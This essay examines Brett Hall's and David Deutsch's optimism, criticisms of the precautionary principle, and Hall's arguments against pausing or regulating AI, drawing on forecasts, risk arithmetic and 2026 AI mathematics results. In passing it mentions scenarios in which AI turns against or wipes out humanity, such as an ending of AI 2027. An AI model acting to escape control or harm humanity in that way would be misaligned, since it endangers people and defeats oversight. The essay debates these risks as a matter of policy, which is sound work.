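# Brett Hall's optimism, the precautionary principle and opposition to AI regulation

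## Who Brett Hall is, and what he means by optimism

Brett Hall is an Australian who trained as a science and mathematics teacher and hosts ToKCast, a podcast about the work of the British physicist and philosopher David Deutsch. Hall argues against pausing, slowing or heavily regulating artificial intelligence (AI). He bases his argument on two ideas from Deutsch. The first is that problems are soluble, and the second is that it is dangerous to follow the precautionary principle. Under that principle, people should hold back from an action they suspect could cause serious harm until someone has shown it to be safe. Both ideas belong to a wider outlook that Deutsch and Hall call optimism, a word they use in an unusual sense. Much of the disagreement over Hall's position on AI is about how much optimism in that sense can justify.

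Hall lives in Sydney. He studied physics and the philosophy of science at the University of New South Wales, trained as a teacher at the University of Western Sydney, and then gained postgraduate qualifications in astronomy, mathematics and the teaching of English, according to the notes to his audiobook *The Farthest Reaches* (2025). At school he had wanted to be an astronomer. Then he picked up Deutsch's first book, *The Fabric of Reality*, in a bookshop. He told the investor Naval Ravikant, in Naval's *The Beginning of Infinity, Part 1* (2021), that the opening chapter of Deutsch's book put into words what he had been trying to do with his life.

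ToKCast (short for "Theory of Knowledge-Cast") has run since December 2018, and Hall had made 262 episodes by May 2026. In his listing for *ToKCast*, he describes it as largely about Deutsch's work. In many episodes he reads a passage aloud and then comments on it at length. Ravikant came across the podcast while rereading Deutsch, recorded a series with Hall in 2021, and interviewed Deutsch jointly with him in 2023 and early 2024. Hall is also an ambassador for the Conjecture Institute, a non-profit that promotes Deutsch's kind of philosophy. He disagreed when the writer Iona Italia called him a philosopher, according to the notes to her podcast episode *Brett Hall*.

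*The Farthest Reaches* began as a series of podcast episodes in September and October 2025. Its subject is what Deutsch calls explanatory universality, the idea that people can understand anything that has an explanation. Over twenty chapters, Hall applies this idea to schooling, IQ, immigration and mental illness, among other things. Chapter 15 is on optimism and chapter 16 on artificial intelligences, and each takes up about ten minutes of a recording more than four hours long. Hall has given both subjects far more time on his podcast, ToKCast, which includes a five-part reply to *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI.

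### Guesses and criticism

Deutsch is a visiting professor of physics at Oxford who works on the quantum theory of computation and advocates the philosophy of Karl Popper (1902–1994) (Ferriss, 2023). In Naval's *David Deutsch* (2023), he told Hall and Ravikant that Popper had only one idea, which is that everything begins with problems and there is no shortcut to solving them. People guess at a solution, then they and others look for faults in it. A guess that survives stands until somebody finds a fault in it or thinks of something better. Observation is one way of criticising theories that people have already thought up, not the source of those theories.

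Hall's example is Arthur Eddington's measurement of starlight bending near the Sun during an eclipse. Physicists had two good theories of gravity at the time, Newton's and Einstein's, and the measurement ruled out Newton's. It did not prove Einstein's, and Hall thinks there are reasons to expect that theory to turn out false as well. He says the same of mathematics, where people can feel certain and still be wrong. Most people are certain that only one straight line can join two dots on a sheet of paper, but if the sheet is bent, a pen pushed through both dots is a second straight line.

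Deutsch's main addition to Popper is that a testable prediction is worth little without a good explanation. Hall borrows an example from *The Fabric of Reality*, the claim that eating a kilogram of grass cures the common cold. Anyone could test this, but nobody should bother, because the claim includes no account of how grass would cure a cold, and if the cure fails, its inventor can switch to 1.1 kilograms. A good explanation is hard to vary. For example, the tilt of the Earth's axis explains the seasons, and nobody can change that detail without spoiling the explanation.

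If every idea may be wrong, nobody can say in advance how wrong. "There is no limit to the size of error we can make," Deutsch said in the same interview. Nobody can foresee future knowledge either, because predicting a discovery in detail would require having already made it. Deutsch, following Popper, calls a claim about the future "prophecy" if it depends on knowledge nobody has yet created. In his notes to a May 2024 episode of ToKCast, Hall writes that the urge to know what the future holds sometimes divides optimism from pessimism.

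### The argument in *The Beginning of Infinity*

Deutsch published *The Beginning of Infinity* in 2011. He argues in an opening passage that all progress has come from a single activity, the search for good explanations. Eliason quotes the passage in *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch*. Deutsch makes the argument for optimism in the ninth chapter, and a magazine later printed a long extract from that chapter as *The Bright Side*.

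He starts from the premise that problems are inevitable. Knowledge always contains mistakes, and each solution brings new problems, so no society will ever be free of problems.

If the laws of physics do not forbid a change that someone wants to make, such as making a sick body healthy, the only obstacle is not knowing how. As an example of a change they do forbid, Deutsch says in Naval's *Deutsch Files II* that a Tesla cannot travel at 1.1 times the speed of light, whatever anyone adds to it. He argues in the book that if people could never bring about some change, whatever they learned, that barrier would itself be a testable regularity of nature, and so a law of physics. This is what he means when he says that problems are soluble. Aaronson notes in *Review of Steven Pinker's Enlightenment Now* that Pinker repeats the phrase.

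The argument also depends on someone being able to create the missing knowledge. Deutsch thinks persons can, because he defines a person as a universal explainer, meaning any being, biological or artificial, that can create new explanations without limit. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough memory and time, so he thinks no mind could have thoughts that humans could never understand. Minds may differ in speed and memory, but he does not think personhood comes in degrees. Hall regards this theory of persons as the most profound idea in the book, and he links it to disobedience because improving a theory requires rejecting some part of the old one.

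This definition is hard to apply, since Deutsch also holds that creativity is impossible to define. He did once name a test, in Naval's *The Deutsch Files I* in early 2024. He said that chatbots understand nothing, and that he would be wrong if they proved the Riemann conjecture, a famous problem about prime numbers. He did not expect them to prove it.

Deutsch also explicitly assumes that no prohibition imposed by the laws of physics is necessarily an evil. People cannot know the future or solve insoluble mathematical problems, but in his view they can flourish without doing either. Together with his other premises, this assumption leads him to what he calls the principle of optimism: "All evils are caused by insufficient knowledge." His plainest example is disease. He argues that a patient is a physical object and no law of physics forbids rearranging that object into a healthy one, so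 there is a cure to be found. He makes an exception for brain damage that has destroyed the knowledge that makes up the patient's personality.

Deutsch uses "caused" in a special sense. When a virus kills someone, he would say that a lack of knowledge caused the death, because it would not have happened had people known enough. He also counts much more than science as knowledge. When the science writer John Horgan asked him in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch* whether war could end, Deutsch said yes and gave the same reason. This means a tyrant's cruelty has to count as ignorance, either the tyrant's own moral ignorance or other people's ignorance of how to stop him. Deutsch and Hall accept this, because both think that morality is objective and that people can discover moral truths much as they discover physical ones. This breadth makes the principle very hard to test, because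 whatever goes wrong, one can always name some piece of knowledge that would have prevented it.

### Hall's version, and what optimism does not promise

Hall follows Deutsch closely but sometimes claims a little more. In Naval's *We're at the Beginning of an Infinity of Knowledge* (2021), he summed up Deutsch's book by saying that humans "can solve all problems" and that progress is inevitable as long as people have good explanations. In March 2022 he devoted an episode of ToKCast to the principle of optimism and wrote in the notes that any moral problem "has a solution which we can find if we try". Deutsch's argument supports the claim that a solution exists, but it does not establish that people who try will find it.

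By 2024 Hall was objecting to claims that progress is inevitable. He told Deutsch, on Naval's podcast, that he was "99 percent" with the accelerationists, an online movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible, but that they seemed to think things must get better. Deutsch called that belief very dangerous because it leads people to ignore dangers. He said that optimism had not stopped the fall of Athens or Florence, and that "We can destroy ourselves if we make the wrong choices." Hall replied that faith in inevitable progress is itself pessimistic, since it turns people into passengers. His 2021 remark is compatible with this if its "as long as" is read as a real condition.

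Both men reject what Deutsch calls blind optimism, which, in the definition that Not Boring quotes, is "proceeding as if one knows that the bad outcomes will not happen". A captain who leaves the lifeboats behind because he thinks his ship is unsinkable is a blind optimist. Deutsch writes that his own optimism is first of all "a way of explaining failure, not prophesying success". When a project fails, the optimist looks for what people did not know instead of blaming fate or concluding that reason has reached its limit. The physicist Michael Berry (2011), who reviewed *The Beginning of Infinity*, wrote that its optimism is "based not on Panglossian reassurance" but on confidence in people's inventiveness.

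That confidence does not include a probability of success. Deutsch's example is the Moon programme. When John F. Kennedy argued for it in 1962, the rocket needed alloys that nobody had invented, and nobody could have calculated the chance of success because it depended on unknown solutions to unknown problems. Rational people still expected that the mission could succeed. This is a good account of why someone might take on a hard project, but it is less help to a person who has to decide how much to stake on the outcome and wants to know what happens if the expectation is wrong.

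### Soluble is not the same as solved in time

Horgan, who spent a week in 2025 at Rat Fest, a gathering of Popper and Deutsch enthusiasts, complained afterwards in *The Infinite Optimism of David Deutsch* (2025) that the outlook reduces too easily to slogans. "Problems are soluble", for example, doesn't mention that a solution may come too late. Deutsch's longer wording includes this limit. He writes that people fail "because we did not know enough, in time", and he allows that "in the short run the only insuperable evils are parochial ones". So some evils do defeat the people who face them, for local reasons such as a deadline or a lack of means.

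He also addresses deadlines. For any evil, any period and any stock of resources, he writes, either the laws of physics forbid eliminating that evil in that period with those resources, or there is a way to do it. This is true, but it is little help in judging whether a problem will be solved in time. Many problems that are soluble in principle become insoluble once a deadline is added. Physics permits a cure for a cancer, but may well forbid curing this patient by Friday with what the hospital has in stock. And where a way exists, somebody still has to find it. Suppose a harm will strike after a time H, and people need a time K to discover the remedy and a further time A to put it to use. At most, Deutsch's argument gives a reason to think that K is finite. A policy works only if K + A is less than H, and the argument doesn't address whether it is.

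Deutsch gives a grim example of soluble problems going unsolved. Several species that could create knowledge once lived on Earth, he told Naval and Hall, "And they all went extinct, all but us." In the first of Naval's *Deutsch Files*, he speculated that *Homo erectus* might have founded a civilisation that would now be two million years old. On his theory, these species were people, able in principle to understand whatever humans can, so their problems were soluble even though they died out.

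The story he tells to illustrate optimism also has a deadline. A king has condemned a man to death, and the man wins a reprieve by promising to teach the king's horse to talk within a year. He tells a fellow prisoner that a lot can happen in a year: the king might die, he himself might die, or the horse might talk. Deutsch considers the man an optimist because he allows for ideas he has not had yet, such as a conjuring trick or an escape. But all the prisoner's hopes depend on that year, which he got by persuading the king to wait.

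A late solution to most evils still does some good. A vaccine that arrives ten years late, for example, still saves the next generation. But a late solution to ruin, a loss from which no recovery is possible, is worthless, because someone must still be alive to correct an error. Deutsch grants that ruin could happen. In the 2023 Naval interview, he said that a stray planet moving at half the speed of light could wipe everyone out tomorrow, and that no known theory rules this out. He refuses to let that possibility guide action, because one could invent endless disasters like it, all without an explanation. That is a fair answer to a bare possibility, but not to a danger whose mechanism someone can explain. He also told Naval and Hall that the only possible existential threat is that the civilisation of the Enlightenment makes bad enough mistakes. Since he sets no limit on how bad mistakes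 can be, his own principles allow that an error could cause ruin.

He and Hall propose making knowledge grow faster. Pollution and the loss of species are legitimate concerns for some people, Hall said in a 2021 conversation on Naval's podcast, but people could solve all such problems "and far more" if they progressed faster. Ravikant agreed, and in Naval's *Pessimism Seems Like an Intellectually Serious Position* he regretted once recording an episode that concluded the world should slow down. Their reasoning is better than it may sound. If nobody can foresee the next danger, nobody can prepare for it specifically, so the best protection is a large general stock of knowledge and wealth. Deutsch points out that Michael Faraday was trying to understand electricity and magnetism and had no idea that generators would be a matter of life and death a century later.

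The reply works well against a danger from outside. An asteroid will arrive at the same time whatever people do, so anything they learn before then is a gain. It is much less clear that the reply works when the growth of knowledge brings the danger closer, because faster growth then shortens both H and K, and the outcome depends on which shrinks faster. Learning to build a dangerous thing and learning to guard against it are separate discoveries. Deutsch gives no reason to think the second will come soon enough after the first, and by his own account of prophecy he could not give one.

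## The argument that precaution is dangerous, and the replies

People who cannot tell whether a danger or its remedy will arrive first may prefer to wait until they know more. The precautionary principle turns that preference into a rule. Deutsch considers the rule itself dangerous, but it has several versions, and his argument works better against some than others.

### Weak and strong versions

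The precautionary principle grew out of German pollution policy. According to a University of Oxford lecture, the government restricted emissions from power stations before there was respectable scientific evidence that acid rain was killing the forests. The principle later appeared in international declarations. In *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*, the philosopher Rupert Read quotes the Bergen Declaration of 1990, in which ministers agreed that "lack of full scientific certainty should not be used as a reason" for postponing action against serious or irreversible damage to the environment. The Rio Declaration of 1992 has nearly the same wording but covers only "cost-effective measures".

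Both declarations contain the weak version. It removes one excuse for doing nothing and leaves governments free to decide how much protection is worth having. In *Precautions & nature*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein counts at least twenty definitions of the principle, and he thinks no reasonable person could object to the weakest.

The strong version of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to introduce a technology. They must show that it is safe before going ahead. According to the University of Copenhagen's glossary entry *Precautionary principle*, they must also set out the alternatives, including not acting at all. Some scholars now propose this for AI. *Regulating AI* (2026), an analysis of policy reports from US states, mentions shifting the burden of proof as an alternative to managing a technology's harms after people have adopted it.

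Deutsch attacks the strong version, and Hall follows him. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch defines the principle as avoiding everything not known to be safe, and he calls it blind pessimism. He concedes that nobody seriously advocates it as a universal policy, but he thinks its assumptions often influence people's plans. His argument therefore does not apply to the Rio wording. Anyone who uses it against a particular regulation has to show that the regulation depends on the strong version.

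### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch argues that blind pessimism makes the same mistake as blind optimism. A blind optimist, like the captain who leaves the lifeboats behind, assumes that his ship cannot sink, while a blind pessimist assumes that anything new is dangerous. "Both are prophetic," Deutsch writes in a passage that Zender quotes, because both claim to know what future knowledge will bring.

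A shipping line that tries to avoid unforeseen disasters by keeping to existing designs and speed records can still lose ships, and it would have no proven designs to use if nobody had ever tried an unproven one. Avoiding everything not known to be safe is safe only if people already know enough to survive.

Most civilisations have fallen, to war, plague or natural disaster. Deutsch argues that a little more knowledge, such as better hygiene or farming, would have saved nearly all of them, while greater caution about innovation would have saved very few, if any. He says they were so poor and ignorant that their caution was "as perverse as expecting a blindfold to be useful when navigating dangerous waters".

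A defender of the principle can answer that the present civilisation is an exception, because it is the first with technology powerful enough to destroy it. Deutsch replies that the principle itself still favours innovation, because nobody can be sure that present knowledge has no dangerous gaps, or that present wealth would be enough to deal with an unforeseen problem. A cautious person should therefore choose the policy that would always have helped in the past, which is innovation "and, in emergencies, even blind optimism about the benefits of new knowledge".

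Naval Ravikant put the argument more briefly when he and Hall interviewed Deutsch in 2023. He said that civilisation has never followed the precautionary principle, so starting now would not be precautionary. Deutsch replied that this is what it means to take a theory seriously instead of only learning its wording. Ravikant's claim does not quite match Deutsch's book, in which Deutsch writes that most of the civilisations that fell had followed the principle enthusiastically. The claim fits the book only if Ravikant meant modern civilisation, which kept innovating.

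The argument refutes the strong version of the principle. A ban on everything not proven safe would rule itself out, because nobody has shown that such a ban is safe. But nobody has shown that innovation is safe either. To reach a recommendation, Deutsch appeals to innovation's record, which is odd support for a follower of Popper. Hall pointed out to Naval (2021), in *The Beginning of Infinity, Part 2*, that every experiment on gravity before 1919 had agreed with Newton's theory. Anyone who gained confidence with each success would have been most confident on the day before the theory failed. A perfect record of surviving new technology may be no better a guide to the future than Newton's record was.

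Deutsch could reply that he is only turning cautious people's faith in the tried and tested against them. He can also argue that we need a general stock of knowledge to meet unforeseen dangers, which doesn't depend on the past record. That need is a strong reason not to give up innovation permanently, but it doesn't show that every innovation is worth trying. Deutsch's own wording allows for exceptions. He writes that the harm an innovation can do is always finite, while the good can be unlimited, provided that the innovation does not destroy the growth of knowledge. Most inventions plainly meet that condition, but people who fear ruin doubt that all of them do.

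### Test flights and wolves

In a later essay, "Optimism, Pessimism and Cynicism", Deutsch grants that caution is always necessary. An airliner should not carry passengers on its first flight, he writes, and nobody should trust the first predator that seems friendly. But he argues that taboos and pessimism are also dangerous, so people should keep the option of experimenting with wolves. The first people to do so did not know they were starting a new species, or that dogs would one day guide the blind.

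This concedes more than it seems to, because "No passengers until the aircraft has proved itself" is the strong version of the principle, applied to passengers. It does not stop progress in aviation because a test flight can show whether the aircraft is safe while risking only a small crew. If the aircraft crashes, engineers can study the wreck and change the design. Deutsch's kind of caution therefore fits any technology that people can try on a small scale first, but it fits poorly where the first serious failure could leave no chance to try again.

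### Hall on sustainability

Hall has covered both the chapter on optimism and the book's seventeenth chapter, "Unsustainable", on his podcast, ToKCast. In the notes to *Ep 51 Ch 17 "Unsustainable" Part 1* (2021), he asks what "sustainable" means "when taken seriously". He compares two makers of science television, David Attenborough and Jacob Bronowski, and asks what would happen if their opposed philosophies drove policy.

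The comparison comes from Deutsch's chapter, which opens with Attenborough's and Bronowski's interpretations of Easter Island. Attenborough presented the islanders, who had cut down their forest, as a warning to a world that is using up its resources. Bronowski saw the rows of nearly identical statues as the work of people who had stopped having new ideas. Deutsch sides with Bronowski. He points out that "sustain" can mean giving people what they need or keeping things from changing, and argues that the two often conflict. People who try to keep their way of life unchanged will sooner or later meet a problem they cannot solve without changing it. This extends the argument against precaution from single inventions to a whole society.

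Easter Island is weak evidence for it, however, because the island's supposed collapse may not have happened. GBH's *Easter Island Origins Preview*, a documentary trailer, refers to new research that challenges the idea that building the statues led to environmental and social collapse.

Hall also argues that pessimism gets more respect than optimism. He told Naval Ravikant that an academic who lists dangers and asks for funding to study them seems intellectually serious, while someone who says people can solve the problem "sounds a little bit kumbaya". Ravikant added that entrepreneurs have the opposite incentive because they profit from optimism. Both may be right about the incentives, but that doesn't show whether a particular warning is true.

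### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein also rejects the strong version, but without relying on Popper or the history of civilisations. He argues that it is incoherent because every regulation creates risks of its own. For example, if a government keeps a new drug off the market until its makers have proved it safe, some patients may die without it. The principle therefore forbids both releasing the drug and withholding it. In Sunstein's words, it "leads in no direction at all". He thinks people who find guidance in it are looking at only some of the risks.

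Deutsch and Sunstein agree that inaction is a choice with its own dangers, but they draw different conclusions. Deutsch says that the precautionary principle, honestly applied, supports innovation, while Sunstein says that it supports no course of action. Sunstein is right about the logic, since neither action nor inaction can pass the principle's test. But his conclusion is less useful to an opponent of regulation, because it leaves officials to compare the risks of both case by case, and he says that protecting nature often makes sense.

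Read answers the charge of paralysis by arguing that people have to ask what is precautionary on balance. Someone who never leaves home for fear of traffic is not being cautious, he says, because a life without exercise has serious dangers too. He admits that this brings back some weighing of risks, but denies that the weighing always has to be a calculation. The principle then needs a way to pick out the risks that should override everything else.

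### Ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), Taleb, Read and colleagues defend a strong principle that puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an action and demands near-certainty that it is safe. But they would use it only where harm could spread through a whole system and end in ruin, such as human extinction. Where harm stays local and people can recover from it, they recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They therefore want severe limits on genetically modified crops but would leave nuclear power largely to normal risk management, because they think the harm it can do is limited and fairly well understood.

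Taleb and colleagues' case depends on what happens when people repeatedly take a small risk of ruin. Suppose each trial of some technology has a 1% chance of causing ruin, and the trials are independent. The chance of surviving every trial is about 50% after 69 trials, 37% after 100, and below 1% after 500. In general, the chance of surviving n trials, each with a chance p of ruin, is (1 − p)^n. For any fixed p above zero, this falls towards zero as n grows. They use the example of a one in ten thousand risk, which also leaves about a 37% chance of survival after 10,000 exposures.

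The arithmetic looks different when people can recover. If each trial carried a 1% chance of a plane crash instead, there would be one crash on average in 100 trials, and engineers would learn from it. Taleb and colleagues conclude that waiting for evidence cannot work for risks of ruin, because the evidence arrives with the catastrophe.

This is the best reply to Deutsch, because it accepts most of what he says. It leaves people free to try nearly everything, and it singles out the kind of case that Deutsch himself treats as an exception, harm that ends the growth of knowledge. But it is hard to apply. Farmers have grown genetically modified crops commercially since the 1990s without a global catastrophe. Taleb and colleagues would answer that the absence of a catastrophe so far is no evidence against the risk of ruin. If so, no amount of safe experience could justify lifting the restriction,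 and the case for it depends on whether their account of how the harm would spread is correct.

### Standing still is also a risk

A Deutschian can answer that waiting is a trial too. A society that stops innovating still faces asteroids, new diseases and the weapons it already has. The formula (1 − p)^n applies to its years of waiting, and p never falls because the society learns nothing. A society that keeps learning may be able to reduce the risk. If the first trial carries a 1% risk and the risk halves with every trial after that, the chance of surviving all of them, however many there are, is about 98%. Ruin is therefore not certain if the risk shrinks fast enough, although Taleb and colleagues say that anyone who keeps taking small risks of ruin will go bust with probability 1. So the ruin argument does not support permanent stagnation, and in the long run it even favours Deutsch's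 view that people need more knowledge to survive.

The length of the long run matters. *Homo erectus*, which Deutsch counts among the species of people that died out, lasted for well over a million years. At that pace, delaying a dangerous technology for ten years to study it adds almost nothing to the natural risk of extinction, though people may die whom the technology would have saved. Civilisations fall much sooner than species do, but people elsewhere survived the fall of Athens and went on to learn from the Athenians. Deutsch's fallen civilisations were therefore recoverable losses, at least for humanity as a whole. But the present may be an exception because, as Taleb and colleagues argue, the world is now so closely connected that damage can reach places that distance once protected.

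Growing knowledge does not necessarily reduce the risk either. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, asks whether science will one day lead to "recipes for ruin". These are simple, cheap instructions that a small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity, for example by making a deadly pandemic. Nobody knows of such a recipe today. Nielsen thinks people will probably discover one under existing institutions, and that superhuman AI would speed up the discovery, though he says he is not offering a detailed argument for this. The order of discoveries matters, because a recipe would be harmless if an effective defence already existed. But he thinks there may be recipes that no defence can stop, and then the only protection would be to suppress the branch of research that leads to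 them. If such recipes exist, general progress would increase the risk.

### Risks that nobody can calculate

Deutsch and Hall would also object to the 1% itself. A casino can work out the odds of roulette because it knows everything the wheel can do, but nobody can calculate the harm from an unknown idea, just as nobody could calculate the Moon programme's chance of success. Joe Walker interviewed Deutsch in *Against Bayesianism* about whether it makes sense to put numbers on beliefs about the future, and Deutsch thinks it does not.

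This is a good objection to precise forecasts of doom, but it counts equally against precise assurances of safety. Read also rules out predicting future creativity, on almost exactly the same grounds as Deutsch. Yet he concludes that this makes precaution more urgent, because without a calculation of the risk, people don't know even roughly how bad things could get, and the worst outcome may be worse than anything they have imagined.

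Read's conclusion follows only if the unknown effects would do more harm than good. He has in mind cases where the possible gain is relatively small and the possible loss is open-ended, and he thinks greenhouse gas emissions are one. Deutsch believes the possible gains from new knowledge are unlimited, so for him the unknown benefits are open-ended too. Taleb and colleagues try to settle the matter by treating ruin as an infinite loss, which outweighs any finite gain however small the probability of ruin. But if halting progress could also end in ruin, both options have an infinite expected loss, and multiplying probability by loss no longer gives a reason to prefer either.

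The remaining test is to ask how a particular harm would come about. Deutsch applies it when he dismisses disasters that are predicted without an explanation, and Taleb and colleagues do something similar when they ask whether a harm could spread. The test screens out invented dangers, but it can miss real ones, because some can't be explained until the discovery behind them is made. Nielsen gives the example of the Hiroshima bomb. To anyone who had never heard of nuclear weapons, it would have seemed obviously impossible that two inert pieces of metal, each small enough for one person to carry, could destroy a city when brought together in the right way. A few decades before 1945, nobody could have given a good explanation of that danger.

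## Hall's case against pausing, slowing or regulating AI

Hall argues that because we can't know future discoveries, confident forecasts of an AI catastrophe are prophecy, and he thinks no one should slow a technology because of them. His longest treatment of the subject is a five-part reaction to *AI 2027*, which runs about three and a half hours and was released on ToKCast in May 2025. He returned to the subject at Rat Fest that year. In December he released "OK Doomer!", a talk on AI and pessimism that he had given to trainee surgeons in Sydney.

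The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It combines numerical forecasts with a story about a company that uses AI to automate its own research. In one ending, the race between developers continues and AI wipes out humanity, and in the other, the developers slow down and some people stay in control. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, said in *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, that each specific detail is unlikely to come true.

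### Forecasts and prophecy

The charge of prophecy comes from Popper, who made the argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He was attacking Marxism and other theories meant to predict the course of history. His first premise is that the growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history. His second, which Deutsch took from him, is that nobody can predict by rational methods how knowledge will grow. He concludes that nobody can predict the course of history.

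The argument also applies to AI. The capabilities of AI systems in 2035, and the defences people will have by then, depend on ideas that nobody has had yet. A detailed forecast of how those capabilities and defences will interact is therefore guesswork, even if it includes graphs.

The objection also counts against forecasts of safety, including Deutsch's own, which may be right but is also a guess about future knowledge. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch called the fear of AI doom "a fad or fashion that's passing by" and guessed that people would not make the mistakes that could lead to a real disaster.

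Popper also ruled out predicting history only to the extent that new knowledge affects it, and he allowed conditional predictions of what will happen if certain conditions hold. One of the books Hall discusses in his Rat Fest talk, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by the AI safety writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has a conditional prediction as its title. Calling that prediction prophecy does not refute it, so Hall has to find a fault in the explanation of why the condition would lead to the outcome.

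Saffron Huang objects to *AI 2027* on different grounds. In a post reproduced in Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, she wrote that trying to predict AI outcomes accurately is "highly counterproductive for good outcomes". Even if forecasting is possible, it can do harm, for instance by persuading people that they have no choice. That worry is close to Hall's complaint about people who treat progress as inevitable, and it doesn't depend on Popper's logic.

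### What a measured trend can show

People can sometimes predict how well a technology will perform without knowing the ideas that will improve it. Engineers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years for decades, although nobody in 1975 could have described the inventions behind the chips of 2005.

AI now has a trend of this kind. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures their "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a system completes half the time. In March 2025, shortly before Hall recorded his series, the longest horizon was about an hour. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public systems reach up to 27 hours. That is nearly five doublings in twenty months, though the comparison is rough because METR used new and harder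 tasks for the later figure. METR puts the current doubling time at about 3.6 months. In 2025, people could guess that the systems of 2026 would have much longer horizons without knowing how those systems would work.

Popper also answered this in the same book, where he wrote that a trend is not a law and that one that has lasted for centuries can change within a decade. A trend continues only while the conditions behind it do. For AI, these include money, chips and a supply of ideas for using them. At the present rate, systems would reach tasks of 2,000 hours, about a working year, in the autumn of 2028, but this projection doesn't explain why the rate should last. METR's tasks are also mostly software tasks with checkable answers.

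The record of longer forecasts is also mixed evidence. In the last part of his series, Hall discusses "What 2026 Looks Like", an essay Kokotajlo wrote in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. A LessWrong commentary also titled *AI 2027* calls the essay "remarkably accurate given the difficulty level of such predictions". The commentary's writer had given Kokotajlo's team notes on the new scenario before publication, so this assessment is not fully independent, and Kokotajlo graded his own predictions in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Still, if even half of a detailed five-year forecast comes true, it is hard to maintain that forecasting AI is impossible in principle.

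The trend supports a forecast about AI systems' abilities. It is much weaker evidence about what very capable systems would do or whether people could stop them, and Popper's argument still largely holds for those questions.

### Do present systems create knowledge?

Hall does criticize the explanation behind the forecasts. In the notes to his Rat Fest talk, he writes that *AI 2027*, Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and every other "Doomer" misunderstand how people arrive at new explanations. He says they assume that AI will create knowledge by some version of Bayesian reasoning. He sees the same misconception among the accelerationists, and blames it on the field, where he says almost nobody thinks the philosophy of science is relevant.

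A Bayesian reasoner gives each theory a probability and revises it when evidence arrives, using the rule P(T|E) = P(E|T) × P(T) / P(E), where T is the theory and E the evidence. The rule applies only to theories that someone has already proposed. It could shift belief from Newton's theory of gravity to Einstein's after the eclipse of 1919, but it could not have produced Einstein's theory in 1850, because a person had to guess it first. Hall thinks present AI systems do not make such guesses. In his view they are tools, so a government has no rival mind to restrain.

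Hall is right that revising probabilities is not the same as having ideas. But nobody has to understand creativity to produce it. Evolution produced human minds without understanding anything, and Deutsch accepts that it creates knowledge. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a wolf can chase a rabbit through a forest it has never seen because of the vast knowledge in its genes. If blind variation and selection could produce creative minds once, a company that trains an AI system might do so again without having the right theory. Hall's criticism would then offer little reassurance, because it would mean that the company did not know what it had made.

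Deutsch would reply that the wolf has no creativity, because another wolf in the same situation would run the same program and do the same thing. He told Patel that animals cannot tell a story, and he called storytelling "the same kind of activity as forming an explanation". Chatbots now tell stories. A Deutschian can say that they only recombine stories people have written, but then storytelling was not a good test of creativity, and some other test is needed to distinguish recombination from creation.

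### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics is a cleaner test, since nobody can copy a proof that does not exist. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its unreleased models had disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with unit spacing gives about 2n pairs. Better arrangements give slightly more, and Erdős thought the limit was n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant. The exponent shrinks towards 1 as n grows, so the number of pairs would grow only slightly faster than n. The model found arrangements that exceed this limit, using ideas from algebraic number theory, a branch of mathematics with no obvious connection to the problem.

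Quanta Magazine (2026) called the result the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model. In *Solving maths won't solve intelligence*, Kucharski quotes the mathematician Tim Gowers as saying he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal "without any hesitation" if a human had submitted it. According to Physics World, the number theorist Arul Shankar said the proof showed that current models can have "original ingenious ideas", but other mathematicians were more cautious.

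Deutsch's public comment was one word, "Amazing". Liron Shapira, the host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, had asked him online whether the disproof was new knowledge, because Hall had argued in an earlier debate with Shapira that AI creates no new knowledge. Shapira complained in *Anthropic's New Hire Should WORRY You, AI is a Math Genius* that Deutsch had not answered as of 22 May.

Over the summer, an AI model also found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao thought it "highly unlikely" that the model had found it by brute force. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* takes his remark as a sign of some creativity.

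On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. A computer checked every step, and the community that maintains the checking software certified the proof the next day. In early 2024, Deutsch had said he would be wrong about chatbots if they proved the hypothesis, so by that test he was wrong.

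A Deutschian could reply that Alpöge steered the work, so the creativity was his. Alpöge did guide the approach, but he also said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A Deutschian could also reply that a proof is not an explanation. That may be so, but Deutsch chose a proof as his test, and dropping it after the result would be an ad hoc change, like raising the dose in the grass cure to 1.1 kilograms after one kilogram failed.

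A better reply, and one not made up afterwards, is that the machines did not choose their problems. In September 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Deutsch whether a future model would convince him if it worked out a theory of quantum gravity and could explain why it had picked that problem and how it had solved it. Deutsch said it would. Hall discussed this at Rat Fest as a possible new test for AGI. So a Deutschian can consistently say that a system which solves the problems people set it, however hard, has not yet shown that it is a person.

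That reply preserves the definition of a person but does little to support the case against regulation. A government can worry about AI without believing that the system picks its own problems, because someone else can pick them. A virus creates no explanations, yet people quarantine it. The claim that "there is no rival mind" addresses the fear that a machine will turn against humanity for its own reasons, but not the fear that a powerful tool will help someone do enormous harm. Deutsch told Walker that he thinks civilisation is in serious danger from bad actors.

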